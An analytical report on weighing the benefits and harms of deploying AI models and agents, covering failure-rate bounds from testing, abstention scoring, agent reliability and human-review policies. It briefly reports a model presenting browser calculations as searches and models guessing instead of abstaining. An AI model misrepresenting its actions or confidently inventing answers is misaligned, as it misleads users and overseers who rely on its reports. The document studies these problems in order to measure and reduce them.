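(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Suppose one severe failure cancels the benefit of 10,000 successes, and every other run succeeds. Using the agent then does more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 runs fail severely. After n runs with no severe failures, the 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate is about 3/n, so the company needs about 30,000 such runs to bring the bound below 1 in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 29,956.

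The number of clean runs needed rises if the agent is less useful. If only 60% of runs succeed and the rest do neither good nor harm, the permitted rate falls to 0.6 in 10,000 and the company needs 50,000 clean runs. One severe failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows for one failure would need about 47,000 runs at a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000. For a permitted rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that roughly three billion clean runs are needed.

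Requiring the upper bound to be low enough is a cautious rule. Someone who cares only about expected net benefit would use the expected failure rate instead. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, the expected rate after n runs without a failure is 1/(n + 2), and about 10,000 runs are enough. But when testing finds no failures, this answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who already had good reason to expect one failure in a million runs would need no test at all. The 3/n bound doesn't require a starting assumption about the failure rate, so it is a sensible standard when the developer and the people at risk disagree about what to assume.

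### What independence assumes

The bound assumes that each run is an independent sample of the work the agent will do. But test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and an agent that handles one variation of a template safely will probably handle the others safely too. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 runs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

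The test must also resemble real use. Kaur points out that if the agent's real tasks differ from the tested ones in an unknown way, a test with no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

An agent's success rate on single attempts can also be a poor guide to what it might do over many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step ten times out of ten. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10.

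Those figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a step never exceeds the rate in the test, whatever has happened so far. This assumption can fail if a hidden factor affects every step. Suppose that in 1% of deployments some setting lets the agent pass every step, and in the rest it passes none. A tester who starts each attempt in a fresh deployment finds a 1% success rate at each step. For a task with two steps and two attempts, the chance of completion would be 0.01% if the steps were independent, but it is actually 1%.

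A company that repairs each failure it finds mainly needs to know how likely a new kind of failure is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper bound on this probability. The bound stays valid however often the company checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. The method counts a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one, and Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm if a single failure could do unlimited damage.

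### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn about rare failures without running the system tens of thousands of times. The researchers measure the probability that each test query will produce a bad output, even if it did not do so in the test. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They can use a line because, if p is the highest probability expected among n queries, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n.

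They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it depends on later queries coming from the same source as the test queries. A tenfold error also matters a great deal when the forecast is close to the permitted rate. Suppose a company made a similar forecast of how often its agent fails severely, and the permitted rate was 1 in 10,000. A forecast of 1 in a million would be much more reassuring than one of 1 in 20,000, because a true rate ten times higher than forecast would still be within the limit.

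OpenAI researchers have tried to make the test itself more like deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers expected the model to use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce. But the method can only count failures that occur in the simulation, so a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens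 once in 10 million.

Importance sampling is meant to get around this limit. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then gives each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the idea to harmful outputs from language models. It is hard to find an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this on 21 simple tasks with a small model, using a billion recorded responses as a reference. No method was accurate while using little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and the basic method of training on real examples of the behaviour needed about a million runs to match them. If the altered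 model rarely fails in one of the original's ways, the estimate will usually be too low, and a company relying on it could deploy an agent that does more harm than good.

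## Language models that can answer or abstain

Net benefit also applies to a language model that can answer a question or reply "I don't know". A correct answer counts as a true positive and a wrong answer as a false positive. Replying "I don't know" to every question is the default strategy of acting on no case.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that matches the clinical formula. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), the weight net benefit gives a false positive. A model's average score on a test is therefore its net benefit per question. They call t a confidence target and recommend stating it in the instructions for each question.

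| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(Their paper prints the penalty at 75% as 2, a mistake that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out.)

With a target of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models keep making things up partly because developers use such scores to select them.

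### When answering pays

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. If the model's confidence is accurate, it should therefore answer only when that confidence exceeds t.

Over a whole test, the model does better than answering nothing when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t. This accuracy is the model's positive predictive value, so the same rule applies to any system with a fixed cutoff. If the alternative is no answer at all, a company should deploy the model only if that accuracy is above the company's threshold.

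Suppose three models each answer half the questions on a test correctly. On the other half, the first model guesses wrongly 59% of the time, the second 11% and the third 4%, and they abstain on the rest.

| Guessing rate | Accuracy when answering | Score at t = 50% | Score at t = 75% | Score at t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 63% | 0.205 | −0.385 | −2.155 |
| 11% | 90.1% | 0.445 | 0.335 | 0.005 |
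| 4% | 96% | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.320 |

All three models have an ordinary accuracy of 50%. At a threshold of 50%, they are all better than always abstaining, but at 75% the model that guesses most is worse. At 90%, the model with the 11% guessing rate is still better than abstaining, but by so little that a test of 4,000 questions could not confirm it, since the 95% confidence interval for its score would run from about −0.06 to 0.07.

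A model can pass this test and still answer too often. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions with certainty, all correctly, then attempts another 100 on which it has a 40% chance of being right. Its accuracy when answering is 540/600, or 90%, but the extra answers lower its score from 0.50 to 0.36.

The other default is to answer every question. Abstaining on some questions is better if the model would have answered less than a fraction t of them correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

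| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to always give its best guess, its accuracy rose only to 21.8%. About 9% of the answers it had withheld would therefore have been right, so withholding them was sensible at any threshold above 9%. Neither model is worth using for these questions at a threshold of 50%.

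### Published guessing rates

The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of the time a model guessed instead of abstaining when it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

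A guessing rate does not determine whether a model passes, because accuracy when answering also depends on how many questions it gets right. If a model's overall accuracy is a and its guessing rate is g, it passes when

a/(1 − a) > g × t/(1 − t)

Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, the highest at the time, and a guessing rate of nearly 90%. The table uses the same 57% accuracy for the newer models to isolate the effect of guessing, and gives the accuracy each would need at two thresholds.

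| Model | Guessing rate | Accuracy when answering, if 57% of all questions are right | Overall accuracy needed at t = 75% | Overall accuracy needed at t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 90% | about 60% | 73% | 89% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 69% | 64% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 73% | 60% | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 92% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% | 11% | 26% |

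GPT-5.5 passes at 50% but fails at 75%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would need to beat GPT-5.5's accuracy by several percentage points to pass at 75%. The two Gemini models very probably pass at 75%, and Argon probably also passes at 90%.

These results apply to questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience. On a company's help desk, where most questions might be easy, a model with a guessing rate of 59% could get 90% of all questions right. It would then be right on 94% of the questions it answers, which meets a threshold of 90%. As with prevalence, the company needs to test the model on questions from its own help desk.

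### Whether models obey a stated threshold

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with instructions that stated the threshold as a reward for abstaining. A reward of 75% of the credit for a correct answer, for example, creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose.

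The four models did not abstain enough. Their scores were positive at a threshold of 50%, ranging from 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, but all were negative at 75% and 90%. At those two thresholds, every model would have done better by always abstaining, which scores zero. Limited knowledge cannot explain the negative scores, because even a model that knows little can abstain.

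A simple check helped. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The figures below are calculated from the scores obtained when the instructions did not mention a threshold.

| Model | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Share answered with the check | Accuracy when answering with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
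| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro comfortably passes at 75% and GPT-5 roughly breaks even. But the check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy would have rejected it.

A model may fail to follow a stated threshold because it overestimates its chance of being right or because it does not apply the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a test that separates these causes. The model receives a candidate answer, the probability that the answer is correct and a threshold, then chooses whether to give the answer or abstain. Because the probability is supplied, a wrong choice cannot be due to the model misjudging its chance of being right.

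*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examined whether confidence affects abstention. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice and, separately, the confidence it stated in words. In the second round, the models answered the same questions but could abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations such as the question's topic.

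To test whether confidence affected the decision to abstain, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting this activity towards the pattern typical of high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and shifting it the other way made it abstain more. In the last experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, and varied that threshold. The models again used their confidence to decide whether to answer.

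This is good evidence that abstention is more than a verbal habit, but it doesn't show that a stated confidence of 75% is reliable. A model can consistently act on its confidence even when that confidence is too high. The researchers corrected the recorded probabilities using another 1,000 questions before analysing them, and a company would have to do something similar. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

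Some models answer even when their internal activity indicates that they shouldn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. A score calculated from each model's internal state just before it replied separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.81. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates for individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

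The researchers identified components that pushed each model towards answering or abstaining. Making the answering components ten times as strong almost eliminated needless abstentions. Making the abstaining components up to 1,000 times as strong still left many unsupported answers. A small classifier trained on the activity of both kinds made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The researchers did not state any penalties in these experiments, so the results concern a model's ability to recognise an unanswerable question. A model needs that ability to apply any threshold well.

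### Prompting for better abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The payoffs are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has the higher expected payoff when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

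Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, which shows the answer it had withheld. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy of withheld answers | Score at t = 50% | Score at t = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
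| Plain question | 97% | 47% | 9% | −0.06 | −0.75 |
| "Say 'I don't know' when uncertain" | 29% | 78% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56% | 68% | 19% | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 65% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.10 |

I-CALM did much better than the plain question, but it failed at the 70% threshold that its own payoffs imply. Only the instruction to abstain when uncertain passed at that threshold. However, that instruction was not a safe choice for other models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 67.5% of the time, and a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions.

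Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM raised the Youden index, their measure of abstention quality, by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. That index suits a threshold equal to the share of questions the model can get right, which is about 45% for GPT-5 mini. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how much I-CALM would help a company whose threshold is 75% or 90%.

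The prompt made the stated confidence more accurate. For GPT-5 mini, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 17 to 10 percentage points. A smaller gap makes it easier to set a cutoff on stated confidence, although a company can also correct for a known gap by moving the cutoff.

A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate, so its accuracy when it answers has to be checked separately. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gave a wrong answer and stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Its answers would be useless to anyone who ignored the stated confidence.

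### Training for better abstention

Training a model on the penalty rule can teach it to answer every question or none. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. The original model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so with a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34, answering everything would earn the same average reward as always saying "I don't know".

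With lower penalties, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of problems, about as often as before. With a penalty four times as high, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. On those problems, answering would almost certainly have been better than abstaining. The model had learned the better of the two default strategies but had not learned to tell the problems apart.

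*Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains how this collapse can happen. The rule is optimal for someone who already knows how likely each answer is to be correct, a result that dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. But training adjusts a model in small steps that depend on its current behaviour. If the model answers with probability q, the adjustment is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% but only about 0.01 when q is 1%. Training therefore does very little to make a model that has nearly stopped answering start again. The part of training that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour weakens in the same way.

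Training with a fixed penalty also prepares a model for only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that needed a separate model for each penalty, and proposes training one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states. The resulting models largely kept their general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with that of other methods. This approach is more promising for a vendor whose customers have different thresholds, while a company with one use may need only one penalty.

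### What a confidence target leaves out

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally bad. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating the load a lift can carry might kill someone. *UtilityBench* (2026) therefore gives each wrong answer its own penalty, so two models with the same accuracy can have different scores. This matters most when a few errors are very harmful. A model that earns 1 point for each of 950 correct answers and loses 3 for each of 50 wrong ones scores 800. If one of those errors loses 1,000 points instead, the score falls to −197, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

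The right penalty also depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A pharmacist who checks every dose can tolerate more errors than a patient who takes the dose immediately. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical for a general benchmark to reflect such differences, so they propose stating a target even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A company that knows its users can do better by estimating the penalty for its own service.

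People rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows one in a test may still guess in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It scores them with a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, without giving them the scoring rule beforehand. This is the more relevant test for a company that buys a finished product and cannot change its instructions.

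Averaging over several targets raises the problem that arose with decision curves. Under the original rule, an error loses 9 points at a target of 90% but only 1 at 50%, so the strictest target can dominate the average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so the penalties become 0.9 and 0.5. This never changes whether answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at a particular target, but it can change which model has the best average.

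Scoring "I don't know" as 0 assumes that nothing useful happens next. Abstaining may be worth more than 0 if a person then answers the question. A reply such as "I would guess 1912, but check" is even harder to score, because its value depends on whether the user checks.

The rule is hardest to apply to long answers, because they usually mix true and false claims. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they accept that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The biography would therefore fail a 75% threshold, even though each claim would pass a 90% threshold. Scoring each claim separately would let a model leave out the doubtful ones and keep the rest. That works for unrelated facts, but in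 medical advice an accurate description of a treatment can be harmful if the diagnosis is wrong.

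## AI agents on tasks with a defined outcome

An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by editing files, running commands or placing orders. If someone can judge each result as right or wrong, net benefit works much as it does for a model that answers questions. The main difference is that running an agent can be expensive, and the company pays for failed runs as well as successful ones.

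Suppose the software company wants an agent to fix the bugs its customers report. Compared with leaving a bug alone, a correct fix brings a benefit B of $100, and a wrong fix does a harm H of $900 because it breaks something else. Each run costs c = $20. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

pB − (1 − p)H − c

This is above zero when p exceeds the required success rate:

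p* = (H + c)/(B + H)

Here p* is 920/1,000, or 92%. An agent that fixes 95% of bugs correctly gains the company $30 per task on average, while one that fixes 90% loses the company $20. Without the running cost, p* would equal the threshold t, H/(B + H). The running cost adds c/(B + H), or two percentage points.

The required rate depends heavily on how much harm a failure does.

| Harm of a failure | Required success rate |
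|---|---|
| $0 | 20% |
| $100 | 60% |
| $900 | 92% |
| $9,900 | 99.2% |

The first row would apply if automated tests caught every wrong fix before it reached customers. Containing failures this way is often easier than making the agent more reliable.

An agent that sometimes gives up can also be worth using at a lower success rate, because giving up does no harm beyond the cost of the run. If it fixes 80% of bugs, gives up on 15% and gets 5% wrong, the company gains $80 − $45 − $20 = $15 per task.

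The success rate that matters is the one in actual use, which may differ from the test result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures how much agents' performance changes when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or users word a request differently. An agent that succeeds on 95% of test tasks but loses a twentieth of those successes under such conditions will succeed on about 90% of tasks in use, which is too few for this company.

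Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Suppose one agent always fixes nine kinds of bug and never fixes a tenth, while another has a 90% chance of fixing any bug. Both have a success rate of 90% if the ten kinds are equally common. But a company can stop giving the first agent the kind of bug it never fixes, so that every fix is right. The researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models.

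### When someone else could do the task

The calculation so far compares the agent with leaving the bug alone. Suppose a programmer could fix 98% of the bugs correctly at a cost of $50 each. The company would gain 98 − 18 − 50 = $30 per task, so the agent has to gain at least that much. If V is the value of the existing alternative, the required success rate becomes

p* = (H + c + V)/(B + H)

This raises it from 92% to 95%. (If V is negative and nobody has to fix the bug, the company should leave it alone, so V is zero.)

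It is often easier to use the alternative's success rate, q, and its cost, k. Since V = qB − (1 − q)H − k, the formula simplifies to

p* = q + (c − k)/(B + H)

The agent can be up to three percentage points less reliable than the programmer without reducing the net benefit, because it costs $30 less and a right fix is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives a similar rule, called the agency threshold, for choosing between an agent and a chatbot. The rule divides the difference in cost by the cost of a failure alone. This leaves out the benefit lost when a task fails, although the paper's formula for the value of a task includes it. Dividing by B + H corrects this.

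The required success rate can fall when failures cost more. The table is based on the assumptions that the alternative succeeds 90% of the time and that a success is worth $100.

| Harm of a failure | Required rate if the agent costs $30 more | Required rate if the agent costs $30 less |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100% | 80% |
| $900 | 93% | 87% |
| $2,900 | 91% | 89% |

The alternative's failures also become costlier as the stakes rise. A $30 difference in cost then matters less, so the required success rate approaches the alternative's 90% from above or below. Alpay and Alpay conclude that a few extremely costly failures favour adopting agents sooner. This is true only if the agent both costs more to use than the alternative and is more reliable.

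The result also assumes that the task has to be done. With a harm of $2,900, the alternative in the table loses $200 per task even before counting its running cost. If the company could leave the task undone, the agent would need a success rate of at least 97%, and costlier failures would raise that figure.

The rule also assumes that a failure does the same harm whoever is responsible. This is doubtful for an agent that acts immediately, because its mistakes take effect before anyone can catch them, whereas a chatbot's user has a chance to notice bad advice before following it. If each of the agent's wrong fixes did $1,900 of harm and each of the programmer's did $900, the agent would need a success rate of 97.5%, compared with 95% when the harms are equal.

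When the cost of failure is uncertain, Alpay and Alpay suggest using a low estimate to be cautious. That works if the agent costs more than the alternative, but if it costs less, a low estimate makes the required rate too lenient, and a high estimate is the cautious choice.

### Adding human review

An agent below the required success rate may still be worth using if a person checks some of its work. Suppose the agent fixes only 85% of bugs correctly. A programmer can review a fix for $30, and 98% of fixes are right after review. If a right fix is worth $1,000 more than a wrong one, reviewing a fix with probability p of being right is worth (0.98 − p) × $1,000. This exceeds the $30 cost when p is below 95%, so 95% is the best cutoff for review if the agent's stated confidence is accurate.

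Suppose 70% of the fixes have a confidence above the cutoff, and 97% of those are right, but only 57% of the rest are.

| Policy | Fixes right in the end | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without review | 85% | −$70 |
| Agent, with every fix reviewed | 98% | $30 |
| Agent, with low-confidence fixes reviewed | 97.3% | $44 |
| Programmer alone | 98% | $30 |

Reviewing every fix is no better than having the programmer do the work. The agent is worth using only because its stated confidence separates good fixes from bad ones. If every fix had the same 85% chance of being right, the programmer would need to review them all.

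### The READY framework

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for choosing a review policy and testing whether it works. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed it at the AI company Scale AI. An organisation using it starts with a reliability target, which is the share of results that must be right after any human review. The procedure has five steps when people review only finished work:

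1. Run the agent on representative cases, recording its stated confidence and whether each result is right.
2. Divide the cases at random into a development set and a test set.
3. On the development set, calculate the reliability and cost of each possible confidence cutoff. Results at or above the cutoff take effect without review, and a person reviews the rest.
4. Choose the cheapest cutoff that meets the target, usually with a margin for error.
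5. Freeze the cutoff and apply it to the test set. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability is at least as high as the target.

If the review rate is e, a share a of the unreviewed results are right, and reviewers get a share q right, then

Reliability = (1 − e) × a + e × q

When every review costs the same, the cheapest cutoff is the one with the lowest review rate.

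The separate test set is necessary because the cutoff that performs best on one set of cases probably does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues found that only 46% of the policies qualified on new cases when they chose cutoffs without a margin, compared with 95% when they required a margin of five percentage points on the development set.

The method was tested on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, split evenly into two sets. In an audit, the agent might have to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It searches the patient's records, applies the relevant medical standard and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "cannot tell". The target was 76%, so a cutoff had to reach 81% on the development set.

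| System | Accuracy without review | Review rate | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

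GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its stated confidence was worse at separating right audits from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5). Choosing audits to review at random would have required a review rate of nearly 50% for either system to reach 81%. Using stated confidence instead therefore saved a good deal of work with Sonnet 5 but much less with GPT-5.4.

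GLM-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.5 but failed because its estimated reliability was barely above the target and its lower bound was well below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no cutoff reached 81% unless every audit was reviewed. It technically qualified, but a hospital would gain little from using it this way.

Coarse confidence values can also make a review rate misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available cutoff overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 reached higher reliability with less review.

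No clinician reviewed the agents' audits for this study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which meant that no policy could exceed 90%. They calculated that the policies would still qualify with reviewer success rates as low as 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Reviewers might do worse than assumed because low-confidence audits are probably harder, so an organisation should measure reviewers' success on those audits in particular.

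The framework also does not establish whether the target is high enough. Ignoring running costs, 76% reliability is worthwhile only if a wrong audit does at most about three times as much harm as a right one does good. If it did nine times as much harm, the required success rate would be 90% before running costs, and none of these policies would meet it.

A policy that meets the right target may still not be the best one. The figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed audits were right, compared with the 90% assumed for reviewed ones. Skipping review is therefore worthwhile only if a review costs more than about 6% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong audit, or about 12% for GPT-5.4. If reviews cost less than the threshold for its model, the hospital should review every audit.

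With READY, an organisation can recalculate the policy from saved results if its target or review costs change. It needs to run the agent again only if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes. READY can also include a limit on severe losses.

### How much work to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for the share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Let a be that share, r the cost of a review, and h the expected harm of an unreviewed action if errors never spread. An error may spread through later actions that nobody reviews, so the formula multiplies h by 1 + βa, where β measures how easily this happens. The average cost per action is

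r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best share:

a* = (r − h)/(2βh)

A person should review everything if the result is below 0 and nothing if it is above 1. The book's examples use β = 1.5.

| Expected harm as a share of review cost | Best share to leave unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 100% or more | 0% |

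(The book describes its 78% example as having a harm of a third of the review cost, but the figure fits a harm of 30%.)

If errors didn't spread, β would be zero and the best policy would be to review every action or none, depending on whether h was above or below r. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be best, because those reviews make the other actions safer.

The formula is a useful reminder that light review can be sensible even when most actions aren't worth checking individually. However, it assumes that reviewers catch every error and that all actions are equally risky. In the bug-fixing example, leaving 70% of fixes unreviewed worked because the company chose the right 70%. Darapaneni and colleagues also say that nobody has estimated the formula's parameters, so companies should not base policy on its exact results yet.

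Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured the trade-off between reliability and oversight using a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. The records follow each purchase from the initial order or request to payment, with an average of about six events each. They built a simple simulated agent that copies what people usually did next in similar situations. It passes the decision to a person if there are fewer than 50 past examples, if a lot of money is involved or if people's past choices varied too much.

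This variation is measured in bits, where two bits is as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely actions. With a limit of two bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could be completed without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. An agent that can handle about half the steps alone might therefore still need a person involved in nearly every purchase.

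The researchers built the agent from the earliest 80% of purchases and tested it on the rest. They counted a purchase as correct if every step either went to a person or matched what actually happened.

| Limit on variation | Human decisions per purchase | Purchases completed correctly | Prediction if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 40.4% |
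| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 35.4% |

The cost formula adds up the cost of automated steps, the extra cost of steps that go to a person and a penalty for each unreviewed error. The same idea can be applied to whole purchases using the table. Tightening the limit from 2.25 to 2 bits takes about 8 more human decisions for each extra purchase completed correctly, and tightening it from 2 to 1.5 takes nearly 13. At $5 per decision, the first change is worthwhile if avoiding a mistake in a purchase is worth more than about $41, and the second if it is worth more than about $63.

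This agent only copied the most common past action, so its low success rates are weak evidence of how well current language models would do. The test also counted any departure from the records as an error, even one that would have worked equally well. A company that has records but no agent yet can still use the method to find which parts of a process are routine enough to automate.

### Longer tasks

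A task with many steps requires very high reliability at each one. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, an agent with a success rate of s per step completes n steps with probability sⁿ. To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, it needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/50), or 99.8%, at each step. At 99% per step, it would complete only 61% of them.

By the 3/n bound, a company would need about 1,400 independent steps without an error to support such a high rate. Testing whole tasks is simpler, since 29 in a row without a failure would support a 90% success rate.

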